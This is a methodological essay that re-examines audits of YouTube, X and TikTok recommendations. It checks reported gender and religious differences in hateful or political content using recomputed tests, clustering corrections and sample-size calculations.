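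If the classifier made mistakes at the same rate for every account, it would make the accounts' feeds look more alike than they were. Mistakes that depended on a video's topic could make feeds look different when they weren't. More of the harmless videos about Shia, Jews and atheists had mostly hateful comments than mostly non-hateful ones. The classifier used comments, so it may have flagged some harmless videos about Shia because of hateful comments. An account that received more of these videos would then seem to receive more hate.

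### What the accounts received

The table lists the main comparisons of recommendations. The paper gives counts only for the groups in the significant results, but several other shares follow from those counts by addition and subtraction. Relative risk is the first group's share divided by the second's. The last column reflects a correction for the number of comparisons.

| Comparison | Hateful share of recommendations | Relative risk | Statistically significant |
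|---|---|---|---|
| Radical Shia and moderate Shia | 33.9% and 26.3% | 1.29 | Yes |
| Moderate Sunni and moderate Shia | 31.8% and 26.3% | 1.21 | Yes |
| Sunni male and Sunni female | 33.1% and 28.5% | 1.16 | Yes |
| All male and all female | Not reported | Not reported | No |
| All Sunni and all Shia | 30.8% and 30.1% | 1.02 | No |
| All radical and all moderate | 31.9% and 29.1% | 1.10 | No |
| Radical Sunni and moderate Sunni | 29.8% and 31.8% | 0.94 | No |
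| Radical Shia and radical Sunni | 33.9% and 29.8% | 1.14 | No |

Search results did not differ significantly by gender, denomination or ideology. This is weaker evidence of no difference than the null results for recommendations, because each account had only 50 search results. For example, a comparison of male and female Sunni accounts had 100 results on each side, too few to distinguish a gap of 4 or 5 percentage points from chance.

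The paper's abstract and list of key findings mention the three significant differences between accounts but leave out the overall comparisons, which found no significant difference. Someone who read only these summaries could easily conclude that men or Sunnis in general received more hateful recommendations, which the audit did not find.

Denomination had no consistent effect. Sunni accounts received more hateful videos than Shia accounts among the moderates but fewer among the radicals, although the difference among the radicals narrowly missed significance. The two gaps almost cancel out, so Sunni and Shia accounts overall were less than one point apart.

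Both significant results on religion use the moderate Shia accounts, which had the lowest share of hateful videos. If those two accounts received so few by chance, both results would be too large. The tests treat each recommendation as a separate observation, even though the 1,000 for moderate Shia came from only two accounts.

Watching radical clerics made a difference only for the Shia accounts. Albadi and colleagues suggest that the line between radical and moderate may be clearer among Shia than among Sunni, which would explain this result. Another possible explanation is that the interviews sorted Shia clerics more accurately than Sunni ones. The gap between the radical and moderate Shia accounts was widest when they opened videos from the search for "Sunni". Among 200 recommendations to each group, the radical accounts received almost twice as many hateful ones as the moderate accounts.

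The evidence on gender is a gap between the Sunni accounts, where the share of recommendations that were hateful was 4.6 points higher for male accounts than for female ones. The researchers note that this is consistent with an earlier audit by Hussein and colleagues, in which men usually received more misinformation than women. Different starting videos are unlikely to explain the gap. In the researchers' data from outside the eight accounts, about 31% of the recommendations attached to hateful videos were hateful, compared with 12% of those attached to other videos. At those rates, the male accounts' share of hateful starting videos would have had to be about 4.6 / 0.19 ≈ 24 points higher than the female accounts' share. The search audit would probably have detected a difference that large.

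The search term mattered much more than the account. Of the recommendations from videos found by searching for "Shia", 43.4% were hateful. The share was 41.8% for "atheists", about 26% for both "Christians" and "Sunni", and 15.9% for "Jews". The highest and lowest shares are 27.5 percentage points apart, while the largest significant difference between accounts is 7.6 points. Brown, Bisbee and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Echo Chambers, Rabbit Holes, and Radicalization Pathways on YouTube*, similarly found that the recommender favours content like the video a user is currently watching. If an audit's male and female accounts opened videos on different topics, researchers could easily mistake an effect of topic for an effect of gender.

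The largest relative risk in the paper is for personalisation in general. Across all eight accounts, 30.5% of recommendations were hateful, compared with 20.8% of those the researchers collected through YouTube's API, which gives software access to YouTube data. The researchers conclude that personalisation increases the risk of hateful recommendations by 46%.

The API and account collections differ in more than personalisation. For the API figure, the researchers started from all 3,000 annotated videos, including the unrelated ones, took the top four recommendations for each, and counted each recommended video only once. For the accounts, they used five search terms, took the top ten recommendations, and counted repeats. They could have isolated personalisation better by opening the same 50 videos in a browser with no account or history.

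### Denomination, ideology and viewing

In this audit, "religious identity" can refer to three things. Denomination is the branch of Islam someone belongs to. Ideology, here radical or moderate, is an outlook that people in either branch may hold. The third is the habit of watching particular clerics, which is the only one of the three that YouTube could observe, since no account stated a religion.

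A journalist who researches sectarian preaching could have the same watch history as the radical Sunni accounts and would presumably get similar recommendations. The audit therefore measures how certain watch histories affect YouTube's recommendations.

The accounts' watch histories are probably not typical of Sunni or Shia users. The interviewees said which clerics they considered moderate or radical but did not say which ones people usually watch, and the accounts watched only videos of clerics for nine weeks. The results therefore cannot show how much hateful content Sunni and Shia users see on average.

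Even if the two sets of histories lead to different recommendations, their religious content may not be the cause. The Sunni and Shia clerics may also differ in popularity, dialect or home country. Any of these could affect which other channels their audiences watch, and therefore what collaborative filtering recommends. An auditor could reduce this problem by choosing pairs of clerics with similar audiences in the same country.

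The results also do not show whom the hateful videos attacked, because the researchers did not use the annotators' records of targets in the classifier or the account comparisons. In the annotated sample, about 34% of hateful videos targeted Shia and 9.5% targeted Sunni. The moderate Shia accounts could therefore have received fewer hateful videos overall than the moderate Sunni accounts but more that attacked their own group.

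### Limits and repeatability

Albadi and colleagues acknowledge that their classifier is less accurate than they would like, partly because hate speech depends heavily on context. They also say they modelled a small number of users from opposite ends of the religious spectrum, and real people watch other kinds of videos, which could change the recommendations. They still consider their method more realistic than earlier audits in which bots watched a fixed list of videos in one session.

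The authors are also cautious about linking recommendations to radicalisation, because people choose among recommendations and extremists may find material through search, other websites or offline contacts. The study's results concern exposure, so they do not show that anyone watched the hateful videos or changed their views.

Nobody can now repeat the whole study as the researchers ran it. They collected the API data in September 2019. In December 2021, Google made private the dislike counts that the classifier used as an input, and in August 2023 it ended the API feature for finding related videos. Researchers could still build eight new accounts by hand and train a new classifier, but YouTube has partly rebuilt its recommender since the original study.

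*Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) reran similar test-account studies on TikTok after three years and found that the situation had changed significantly. The work took about nine person-months. Data obtained under European privacy law also suggested that TikTok's recommender may have ignored some of the accounts' explicit actions. Anyone repeating the Arabic audit could likewise download each account's data from Google and check that it shows the intended gender and watch history before comparing the recommendations.

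## Checking whether a reported difference is real

The male Sunni accounts received 331 hateful recommendations out of 1,000, and the female Sunni accounts received 285 out of 1,000. Readers can check a difference like this in several ways, often using only the published counts. In this case, the checks leave the finding uncertain. The gap may be real, but four accounts are too few to establish it.

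### Recomputing the test

The cheapest check is to repeat the arithmetic. Albadi and colleagues used a chi-squared test, which compares the observed gap with the gaps that chance would produce if both groups had the same underlying rate. For two groups of n recommendations each, the statistic is

χ² = (h₁ − h₂)² / [2h(1 − h) / n]

Here h₁ and h₂ are the two hateful shares and h is their average. The counts give 0.046² / (2 × 0.308 × 0.692 / 1,000) ≈ 4.96, but the paper reports 5.40. Both values exceed the threshold of 3.84, so the difference is significant at the 5% level either way. The p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if only chance were involved, rises from 0.020 to 0.026.

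The paper's two significant results on religion are also slightly off. Recalculating from the counts gives 13.73 instead of 13.66, and 7.34 instead of 7.44. These differences are too small to matter on their own, but the gender result is close enough to the threshold that the later checks should start from 4.96.

### Counting accounts instead of videos

The test treats the 2,000 recommendations as independent observations, but the researchers assigned gender to accounts. *Experimental Designs for Preclinical Neuroscience Experiments* distinguishes the experimental unit, the smallest thing to which researchers can independently assign a treatment, from the observational unit, which they measure. In this audit, the account is the experimental unit and the recommendation is the observational unit. Confusing the two is called pseudo-replication, and it inflates the sample size and produces false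 positives. *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies* gives the example of taking two blood samples from every rat, which doubles the number of samples but not the number of rats.

The comparison uses one radical and one moderate account for each gender. A permutation test shows how little evidence four accounts can provide. If the gender setting has no effect, the labels "male" and "female" are arbitrary, so the auditor reassigns them in every possible way and counts how often the gap is at least as large as the observed one.

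There are only six ways to label two of the four accounts male. Even if the two male accounts had the two highest shares, one of the six arrangements would produce that result, so a one-sided p-value cannot go below 1/6, or about 0.17. A two-sided test also counts equally large gaps in the other direction, so its p-value cannot go below 1/3. *Psychological empowerment and relational catalysis*, a study of graduate teaching with three groups, also had only six possible permutations and acknowledges that its test could not confirm anything.

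The smallest possible p-value falls quickly as accounts are added. Three accounts on each side allow 20 arrangements and a two-sided p-value of 0.10 at best, while four on each side allow 70 arrangements and a p-value of 0.03. This fits a rule in *School-Based Sexual and Reproductive Health Services for Prevention of Adolescent Pregnancy*, a trial in Uganda, which requires at least four clusters in each group, or six matched pairs. The Arabic audit compared all four male accounts with all four female accounts and found no significant difference.

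The published totals do not even show whether the male account received more hateful videos in both pairs. The radical Sunni accounts received 298 hateful recommendations between them and the moderate ones 318. Both of these patterns fit every published total:

| | Radical male | Radical female | Moderate male | Moderate female |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar gaps | 160 | 138 | 171 | 147 |
| Opposite gaps | 180 | 118 | 151 | 167 |

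The top row would be modest evidence of a consistent effect. In the bottom row, a large gap in one pair outweighs a smaller gap in the other direction. Publishing the count for each account would show which row is closer to the truth.

### Allowing for clustering

Recommendations also come in batches, because each starting video supplied ten of them. If an account opens a sectarian sermon, several of the ten may be hateful for the same reason, so they provide less information than ten unrelated recommendations would. The usual correction is the design effect, which *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* gives as

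Design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

The number of observations in each cluster is m. The intracluster correlation, ρ, is the share of the total variance that lies between clusters, as *Statistical Considerations for the Design and Analysis of Pragmatic Trials* defines it. If ρ is 0, the observations are independent. If it is 1, everything in a cluster is the same and ten recommendations are worth one. Dividing χ² by the design effect gives an approximate corrected value, here with m = 10:

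| ρ | Design effect | Corrected χ² | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 4.96 | 0.026 |
| 0.02 | 1.18 | 4.21 | 0.040 |
| 0.05 | 1.45 | 3.42 | 0.064 |
| 0.10 | 1.90 | 2.61 | 0.11 |

The result stops being significant when ρ passes about 0.03. Albadi and colleagues do not report ρ, but we can estimate it roughly from their other figures. About 38% of the accounts' starting videos were hateful. If these led to hateful recommendations 31% of the time and the others 12% of the time, as in the API data, the variance between starting videos would be 0.38 × 0.62 × 0.19² ≈ 0.0085. Dividing by a total variance of about 0.155 gives ρ ≈ 0.055. Part of this comes from the five search topics, which were the same for every account and so cannot create a gap between men and women. Without them, ρ is about 0.04, still slightly above 0.03. Other similarities between recommendations, such as a shared channel,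 would raise ρ.

The account is a much larger cluster, with 500 recommendations. At that size, even a ρ of 0.001 gives a design effect of 1.5, which lowers χ² to 3.3, so the result is no longer significant. For this reason, Morosini and colleagues calculated their errors on X by account.

### Comparing the same starting videos

The accounts started from their own search results, so a difference in starting videos could explain part of the gap, though probably not all of it. At the rates above, each extra hateful starting video per 100 adds about 0.19 percentage points to an account's share of hateful recommendations. The 4.6-point gap is only about half a point above the significance threshold, so three more hateful videos among the male accounts' 100 starting videos would account for that half point. The search audit could not have detected such a small difference, because with 100 results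 on each side, a gap had to reach about 13 points to be significant.

The researchers could check this without creating new accounts because they saved the search results. They could compare recommendations for only the starting videos that both accounts in a pair had opened. If the gap disappeared, the gender setting might still affect exposure, but it would do so through search.

### Many comparisons and one subgroup

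An auditor who makes enough comparisons will find a statistically significant difference by chance. With eight independent comparisons and no real differences, the probability of at least one p-value below 0.05 is 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%.

Albadi and colleagues used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false findings among those an auditor reports. The auditor ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with a limit of 0.05 × rank / number of comparisons. The auditor finds the largest p-value within its limit and accepts that result and all those ranked before it.

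The previous section's table had eight comparisons of accounts. Recomputing their p-values from the counts and treating all eight as one set gives these five at the top:

| Rank | Comparison | p-value | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Radical Shia and moderate Shia | 0.0002 | 0.006 |
| 2 | Moderate Sunni and moderate Shia | 0.007 | 0.013 |
| 3 | Sunni male and Sunni female | 0.026 | 0.019 |
| 4 | Radical Shia and radical Sunni | 0.049 | 0.025 |
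| 5 | All radical and all moderate | 0.054 | 0.031 |

The p-value for the gender result is above its limit, and would be slightly above it even with the printed χ² of 5.40. No value of the unpublished p-value for all male and all female accounts would change that. Albadi and colleagues nevertheless report an adjusted p-value below 0.05. They may have corrected a different set of comparisons, since the result would pass if these top three belonged to a set of only five. The paper does not list the set, so readers cannot check. An auditor can avoid this problem by publishing the full list of comparisons before collecting data.

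The gender difference appeared in a subgroup after the overall comparison had found nothing significant, a problem that corrections of this kind don't solve. Concluding that gender matters for Sunni accounts but not for Shia ones requires a test of the difference between their gender gaps. If the Shia accounts had a gap of 1 point in the same direction, the two gaps would differ by 3.6 points, with a standard error of about 2.9 points even if every recommendation were independent. A difference of that size could easily be chance.

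A subgroup finding is best treated as a hypothesis to test in a new audit. The researchers noticed the Sunni gap because it was large, and chance probably contributed to its size, so a test on the same data would be biased towards confirming the hypothesis. A new audit could state in advance that Sunni male accounts will receive more hateful recommendations than Sunni female ones, then test only that prediction on new accounts. It should be large enough to detect a smaller gap, since the gap would probably shrink.

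### Correcting for labelling errors

The counts of 331 and 285 are videos that a classifier flagged, including some harmless videos and leaving out some hateful ones. If the classifier's error rates are known, an auditor can estimate the true shares. The flagged share is

flagged share = sensitivity × true share + false-positive rate × (1 − true share)

Sensitivity is another name for recall. Rearranging gives

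true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

The researchers checked 100 recommended videos, and their results give a sensitivity of 6/8 = 0.75 and a false-positive rate of 4/92 ≈ 0.043. The corrected shares are (0.331 − 0.043) / 0.707 ≈ 41% for the male accounts and (0.285 − 0.043) / 0.707 ≈ 34% for the female accounts.

The correction increases the gap from 4.6 to 6.5 points, but it doesn't strengthen the evidence that the gap is real. It divides the gap and its chance variation by the same number, so the ratio between them stays the same.

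The corrected shares are also very uncertain, because the sensitivity was estimated from only eight hateful videos. A 95% confidence interval for six out of eight runs from about 35% to 97%. A sensitivity of 97% would give shares of 31% and 26%, while 35% would give an implausible 94% and 79%. Also, only 20 of the 100 videos were first-level recommendations like those the accounts received. The other 80 came from further along the chain, where more videos had nothing to do with religion and were probably easier to classify. Using the sensitivity of 0.71 and false positive rate of about 0.2 from the test on search videos, the shares would be about 26% and 17%.

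All these calculations assume that the classifier makes errors at the same rate for male and female accounts. Suppose that 38% of the recommendations to each group were truly hateful, but the classifier wrongly flagged 11% of the harmless videos recommended to male accounts and only 4% of those recommended to female accounts. That alone would produce a gap of more than 4 points. Annotators could check for this by labeling a random sample of recommendations from each group without knowing which account had received them. A few hundred from each group would give much better estimates of the error rates than the existing check.

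### Checking what a percentage increase is measured against

The researchers attribute the 46% increase to personalisation, but they measured it against an API baseline collected with different search terms and list lengths. The paper gives no dates for the account audit, so the two datasets may also come from different times. A change in what was on YouTube could then look like an effect of personalisation.

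The baseline also leaves out repeated recommendations, which the account figure includes, and this could affect the comparison. Across all five levels of the paper's API data, hateful videos made up 12.15% of the distinct videos but 14.8% of the recommendations, because YouTube recommended hateful videos more often than others. Counting repeats therefore raised the hateful share by a factor of about 1.22 without any personalisation.

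If the same factor applied to first-level recommendations, the baseline would be about 25.3% instead of 20.8%. The accounts' 30.5% would then be about 20% above the baseline, less than half the reported increase. The factor may be different at the first level, but the researchers could find out by recounting their existing data.

### Running identical twin accounts

The checks so far estimate ordinary variation indirectly. An auditor can measure it directly with twin accounts, which have the same settings and follow the same rule at the same time, so any difference in what they are shown is ordinary variation.

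In *Measuring Personalization of Web Search* (2017), Hannak and colleagues included a duplicate account in each of their experiments on search engines, which they ran in 2012 and 2013. They explain that identical accounts might get different results because the search index changes constantly, data centres can hold different versions of it, and companies test changes on some users. Even so, when they ran the same Google searches in two identical browsers, the results were almost always the same, though often in a slightly different order. *Auditing E-Commerce Platforms for Algorithmically Curated Vaccine Misinformation* (2021), an audit of Amazon, counted a difference in search results as personalisation only if it was greater than the difference between twin accounts.

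TikTok is far noisier. For *An Empirical Investigation of Personalization Factors on TikTok* (2022), Boeker and Urman ran pairs of identical accounts that scrolled without interacting, and about two-thirds of the posts in each pair's feeds were different. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* measured the similarity of the videos' hashtags instead. Feeds of accounts with the same setup were on average only 11% similar, ranging from 2% to 28%. With a range that wide, a single pair of identical accounts could give a badly misleading estimate of the noise, so an auditor needs several pairs.

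The Arabic audit had no twins. Anyone adding them should compare their hateful shares as well as the overlap between their feeds, because two feeds can have no videos in common and both be 30% hateful. If each pair of twins differs by some gap g, then the standard deviation between identical accounts is

σ = √(average of g² / 2)

The chi-squared test assumes a value for σ. If all recommendations are independent, σ for identical accounts with 500 recommendations each should be √(0.308 × 0.692 / 500), or about 2.1 points. The difference between the average of two accounts and the average of two others has the same standard deviation, so the observed gap of 4.6 points is about 2.2 standard deviations from zero. If σ measured from twins were 3 points instead, the gap would be only 1.5 standard deviations from zero, and chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in eight.

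### How many accounts would detect a 5-point gap

Suppose an auditor wants to repeat the Sunni comparison and expects 28.5% of recommendations to be hateful for female accounts and 33.5% for male ones. They want an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the 5% significance level. If every recommendation were independent, the number needed in each group would be

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × h(1 − h) / d²

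If the gap d is 0.05 and the average share h is 0.31, a study needs about 1,340 recommendations per group. Three accounts per group could supply these if each collected 500. In the calculation, 1.96 corresponds to the significance level and 0.84 to the 80% chance of detection.

Because recommendations to the same account are not independent, the auditor multiplies n by the design effect, now with m = 500, and divides by 500 to get the number of accounts:

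| ρ within an account | Standard deviation between accounts | Design effect | Accounts per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.1 points | 1.0 | 3 |
| 0.001 | 2.5 points | 1.5 | 5 |
| 0.01 | 5.1 points | 6.0 | 17 |
| 0.05 | 10.5 points | 26.0 | 70 |

Twin accounts would show which row is realistic. For X, a rough calculation from Morosini and colleagues' confidence intervals for gender gives standard deviations of about 4 to 17 points, depending on the type of content. Their outcome was a difference between two feeds, so these figures may not apply to YouTube, but they suggest that the top two rows are optimistic. Those rows also rely on an approximation that works poorly with so few accounts. According to *Permutation‐based multiple testing corrections for P‐values and confidence intervals*, ordinary standard errors are likely to be biased with seven clusters per group but not noticeably biased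 with 14 or more. Permutation tests are exact with any number of clusters.

Adding accounts helps much more than collecting more videos from each account. At a ρ of 0.01, doubling the videos per account from 500 to 1,000 reduces the requirement only from 17 accounts per group to 15, and no number of videos reduces it below 14. *Sample size calculations for cluster randomised controlled trials* (Hemming, Girling and colleagues, 2011) shows that the number of clusters in each group must be greater than the number of independent observations needed multiplied by ρ. Here the clusters are accounts, and the minimum follows from 1,340 × 0.01 = 13.4.

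The same formula gives the smallest gap that a fixed number of accounts can reliably detect:

d = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(2h(1 − h)ρ / k)

With k = 2 accounts per group, as in the Sunni comparison, and ρ = 0.01, the smallest gap an audit can reliably detect is about 13 points, however many videos each account collects. An audit of this size would usually miss a true gap of 5 points.

The auditor should also create more accounts than the calculation requires. TikTok banned five of the accounts in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* towards the end of the audit and 15 more afterwards. Morosini and colleagues planned 1,120 accounts but could deploy only 826, mostly because accounts failed verification. At that rate, an auditor who needs 17 working accounts per group should plan for about 23.

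## Changing only the gender shown on the account

Even an audit with many accounts can mistake other differences between them for an effect of gender. Few researchers have changed the gender on an account while keeping its behaviour the same. The two most informative attempts looked at conspiracy videos on YouTube in 2019 and posts on X during the 2024 US election. Neither gives good evidence that gender has a consistent effect, but the X experiment doesn't rule out that it affects different users in opposite directions.

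### Conspiracy videos on YouTube

In *Measuring Misinformation in Video Search Platforms*, Hussein, Juneja and Mitra (2020) audited YouTube for conspiracy theories about the 9/11 attacks, the moon landing, the flat Earth, vaccines, and "chemtrails", the chemicals that planes supposedly spray. A workshop paper from the same project, *Investigating the impact of personalization on misinformation present in algorithmically curated content* (Juneja and Mitra, 2020), gives the results by gender. The team scored each of 2,943 different videos as promoting a conspiracy theory (1), debunking one (−1) or doing neither (0).

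The first experiment used eight new Google accounts, one for each combination of two genders and four age groups. Bots logged in from the same location, ran the same 49 searches at the same time and saved the top 20 results. Gender made no significant difference. The researchers used the Mann–Whitney test, which compares every result from the male accounts with every result from the female accounts and measures how often the male result scores higher, counting ties as half. If the groups didn't differ, this share would be about 50%, and the published figures imply 49.98%.

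This result applies only to search. The workshop paper's introduction extends the conclusion to recommended videos, but the researchers did not collect recommendations from accounts without a watch history. The audit therefore doesn't show how the gender field affects a new account's recommendations, where it might matter most.

In the second experiment, 24 accounts per topic built up a watch history. Eight watched the 20 most popular videos promoting the conspiracy theory, eight watched neutral videos and eight watched debunking videos. The researchers then collected search results, the video YouTube queued to play next, and the top five recommendations. Male and female accounts in each set had watched the same 20 videos in full, so comparing them measures the effect of the gender field with watch history held fixed.

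Four comparisons of all the male accounts with all the female accounts were significant:

| Subject | Videos watched | Where the difference appeared | Higher misinformation score | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat Earth | Neutral | Top five | Male | 0.004 |
| Vaccines | Neutral | Top five | Male | 0.02 |
| Moon landing | Neutral | Next video | Female | 0.03 |
| Vaccines | Promoting | Next video | Male | 0.04 |

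A fifth difference appeared in the top five after promoting vaccine videos, but only between the accounts aged 18 to 34. Gender had no significant effect for 9/11 or chemtrails.

Five subjects, three kinds of history and three places to look gave 45 possible comparisons of men with women. Chance alone would make about two of them significant, and would make four or more significant about one time in five if the comparisons were independent. None of the four results would pass the Benjamini–Hochberg correction across all 45. The flat Earth difference is also small, since a recommendation to a male account would score higher than one to a female account about 53% of the time, again counting ties as half.

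Among accounts aged 50 or older that watched neutral flat Earth videos, the male account received more misinformation than the female one, with a p-value below one in a million. But there was only one account of each kind, and the test treated the roughly 100 recommendations to each as independent. In the same experiment, the accounts aged 50 or older had lower scores than every other age group. If the older woman's account happened to get an unusual set of recommendations, that one account could explain the age result and both gender results.

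Watch history had a more reliable effect. It significantly changed the top five recommendations for all five topics, though not always in the expected direction. Accounts that watched anti-vaccine videos received more videos debunking anti-vaccine claims. Hussein and colleagues state in their abstract that demographics affect the misinformation users are shown once they have a watch history. The evidence for gender is too weak to support that as a general conclusion.

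The closest re-run, *An Audit of Misinformation Filter Bubbles on YouTube* (Tomlein, Pecher and colleagues, 2021), reused many of the original searches and videos in March 2021 but did not test gender again. It set every account's gender to "rather not say" and used unisex first names, a sensible choice for a study of watch history because it kept gender from adding noise. Later studies add little evidence about gender. ISD's *Pulling Back the Curtain* (2024) found few conclusive signs that differences between YouTube accounts came from age or gender. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), an audit of TikTok advertising, compared teenagers with adults of the same gender. Its beauty accounts were female and its fitness accounts male, so comparing them could not separate the effect of gender from that of interests.

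### Fixed behaviour and different names on X

Morosini and colleagues designed their experiment on X to separate gender from behaviour. They created 14 personas, fictional users with an age, gender, city, race, education level and political outlook. The demographics came from US census data and the outlooks from the Pew Research Center's classification of American voters. They used each persona as a fixed prompt for GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, which read the posts in the account's feed and decided whether to like each one, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it.

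The researchers planned 80 accounts for each persona and randomly divided them into four groups of 20. One group showed the persona's own characteristics. The other three groups each changed one signal: age, location or gender.

In the gender group, the display name changed but the prompt did not. If the persona was a man, GPT-4o kept acting as that man under a woman's name. Eight personas switched from male to female names, and six switched from female to male.

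The researchers also asked GPT-4o for 100 full names that would suit someone with the persona's characteristics and assigned gender, then drew from the list at random. Using many names is better than using one "John" and one "Mary", because any single name may also suggest an age, a class or an ethnic background. The profile pictures showed landscapes and other subjects without people.

The accounts ran from 5 to 28 November 2024. Each had eight ten-minute sessions a day, approximately, half on the algorithmic For You feed and half on the Following feed, which shows posts from followed accounts in reverse-chronological order. GPT-4o was prompted to respond to at least 20% of posts, and it responded to about 63%. The rate was between 62.5% and 63.7% in all four groups, which is good evidence that behaviour did not vary with the signals.

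GPT-4o's behaviour was unusual. It opened the replies to 57% of posts, whereas few people read the replies to most posts they see. It liked 6% of posts and followed only 13 authors in more than 240,000 interactions. The comparison of names is still fair because every group behaved this way, but X may respond differently to a name on an account that is used more typically.

### Measuring what the algorithm adds

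The researchers measured six types of content: political, right-leaning, left-leaning, toxic and polarising posts, and posts by authors with more followers than the median. For each account and day, they calculated

Lift = share of the For You feed − share of the Following feed

Political posts made up 38.0% of the Following feed on average and about 43.4% of the For You feed, a lift of 5.4 points. A gender effect is a difference in this lift between accounts that are identical except for a male or female name. If the lift were 6 points with male names and 5 with female names, the effect of a male name would be 1 point.

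Subtracting the Following feed removes variation from whom each account follows, but it could also remove part of a gender effect. Before the experiment began, GPT-4o chose accounts to follow from X's suggestions. If X suggested more political accounts to users with male names, their For You and Following feeds would both become more political, and the lift might stay the same. An audit of total exposure should therefore also report the effect of the name on the For You share alone.

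To estimate the average effects, the researchers fitted this regression:

Lift = day + persona + β₁ × location + β₂ × age + β₃ × male name + controls + error

The day term absorbs anything that affected every account on a given date, such as the election result. With the persona term, the regression compares accounts only with others that have the same prompt. "Male name" is 1 for a male name and 0 for a female one, so β₃ is the average effect of showing a male name, in percentage points. Location is 1 if the account appears to be in a more urban state than its persona, −1 if in a more rural one and 0 if unchanged. Age is coded the same way. The controls are the hours the account was active and the time since its creation.

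The researchers assigned the names at random within each persona, so a clear β₃ would be evidence that the name caused the difference.

### No average effect of gender

The regression found no significant effect of a male name on any of the six outcomes:

| Content | Share of Following feed | Effect of a male name on lift | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 38.0% | +0.9 points | −1.45 to 3.25 |
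| Right-leaning | 14.9% | −0.4 | −1.58 to 0.78 |
| Left-leaning | 6.5% | +0.3 | −0.48 to 1.08 |
| Toxic | 3.9% | −0.1 | −0.69 to 0.49 |
| Polarising | 14.0% | −0.7 | −2.07 to 0.67 |
| High-reach authors | 64.5% | −0.1 | −2.84 to 2.64 |

These intervals make a large average effect unlikely, though a male name might still add 3 points of political content, or none. For rarer types of content, a change of a few points can be proportionally large. The For You feed's baseline lift for toxic posts was only about 1.15 points, so a reduction of 0.69 points, at the edge of the interval, would remove more than half of it.

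The evidence for an effect of the other two signals was only slightly stronger. Showing an older age raised the lift for toxic posts by 0.8 points, and showing a more urban location lowered the lift for polarising posts by 1.6 points. Both effects were significant on their own, but neither remained significant after a correction for the 18 tests.

### Effects that differ between personas

An average effect near zero can result from effects in opposite directions. If a male name added 3 points of political content for half of the personas and removed 3 points for the other half, the average effect would be zero even though the name changed every account's feed. This could happen if, for example, X treated a male name as a sign of interest in politics only when the account also read posts about sport.

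Morosini and colleagues looked for such a pattern by estimating a separate effect for each persona and signal. This gives 14 × 3 = 42 coefficients for each of the six outcomes, or 252 in total. For each outcome, they then tested jointly whether all 42 coefficients were zero. They rejected that hypothesis for all six outcomes, with p-values of 0.011 for right-leaning posts, 0.022 for polarising ones and below 0.001 for the other four. All six results remained significant after a correction for multiple tests.

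Of the 252 individual coefficients, 26 were significant at the 5% level, about twice the 13 expected by chance. Left-leaning posts varied most, with seven significant coefficients out of 42, but no signal had a significant average effect on them.

This is evidence that X responded to at least some of the signals for some users. It is weaker evidence about gender, because the joint tests also include age and location. The researchers write that gender and location account for most of the variation, particularly for left-leaning and polarising posts, but they don't report a joint test of the 14 gender coefficients alone, which anyone with the data could run.

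The sign of each coefficient in the persona-level regression depends on the persona's own gender, because the regression measures the change from that gender to the other one. If a male name always added 1 point, the eight personas that switched to female names would have coefficients of −1, and the six that switched to male names would have coefficients of +1. A chart of these coefficients would make a single effect look like two opposite ones. The average regression doesn't have this problem because it codes every male name as 1.

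The count of 26 also warrants caution because the results are not independent. Each persona's three coefficients use the same baseline group, so if that group happened to get an unusual feed, all three would move away from zero together. The outcomes overlap too, since every right-leaning or left-leaning post is also political. Significant results can therefore cluster, which makes an excess over 13 less surprising than it would be with 252 separate experiments.

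The joint tests account for the shared baseline, but testing many coefficients at once can produce too many false positives when groups are small. The 826 accounts were split across 56 combinations of persona and condition, an average of about 15 per group. The results for right-leaning and polarising posts are the most doubtful because they are closest to the significance threshold. A permutation test that shuffled the four conditions among the accounts of each persona would show whether the results hold.

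Small groups also make the individual coefficients very imprecise. The interval for political content in the table implies that accounts with the same persona typically differed by about 15 points in their average lift. For a single persona, with 15 accounts in each of two groups, the 95% interval would then extend about 11 points either way:

1.96 × 15 × √(2/15) ≈ 10.7

An effect of 5 points would usually go undetected, and an estimate that reached significance would probably be too large. The researchers call this part of the analysis exploratory and advise against interpreting individual coefficients in isolation. The result for a single persona is therefore not enough to conclude, for example, that X shows conservative women more political content than conservative men.

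### A null result for a name

Even a perfectly precise zero for the display name would not show that X ignores gender, since X may not have registered the gender that the name suggests. If wrong and missing guesses are equally common for male and female names, then

measured effect = (share guessed correctly − share guessed wrongly) × effect of the guess

If X guessed 80% of the accounts correctly and 10% wrongly, and made no guess for the rest, the experiment would measure only 70% of the effect, and the upper limit for political content would therefore rise from 3.25 points to about 4.6. If X didn't use names to guess gender, the experiment could not detect any effect of the guess.

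X could also infer gender from behaviour, which still followed the persona's original gender when the name changed. The experiment excludes the effect of group-typical behaviour by design, so it cannot support a general claim that gender doesn't affect what X shows. The accounts were new, and the election made political posts unusually common.

X has since changed its recommender, and Morosini and colleagues point out that outsiders cannot verify the code it released in 2026 without the model's weights and the production data. Their results are therefore evidence about X in November 2024. Measuring the effect of an account's name now would require repeating the experiment, preferably with more accounts per persona and a joint test for gender planned in advance.

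### Profiles of children and teenagers

In *#BigTech @Minors*, Hilbert, Cingel and colleagues (2025) tested YouTube, Instagram and TikTok. They created 396 profiles and collected recommendations in April and May 2023, according to *Catching Dark Signals in Algorithms* by Xue, Nishimine and colleagues (2025), a later analysis of the same data. Each profile represented an 8-year-old, a 16-year-old, or a 16-year-old struggling with their mental health. Within each type, the researchers varied gender (female or male) and race (Black or white), making 12 combinations.

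Hilbert and colleagues' main results concern behaviour. They wanted to know whether platforms could detect children who give a false age when they sign up. After one session, accounts that behaved like 8-year-olds received almost seven times as much child-directed content as those that behaved like 16-year-olds. Accounts that behaved like struggling teenagers received over 30% more problematic content and over 70% more distressing content than other teenagers' accounts.

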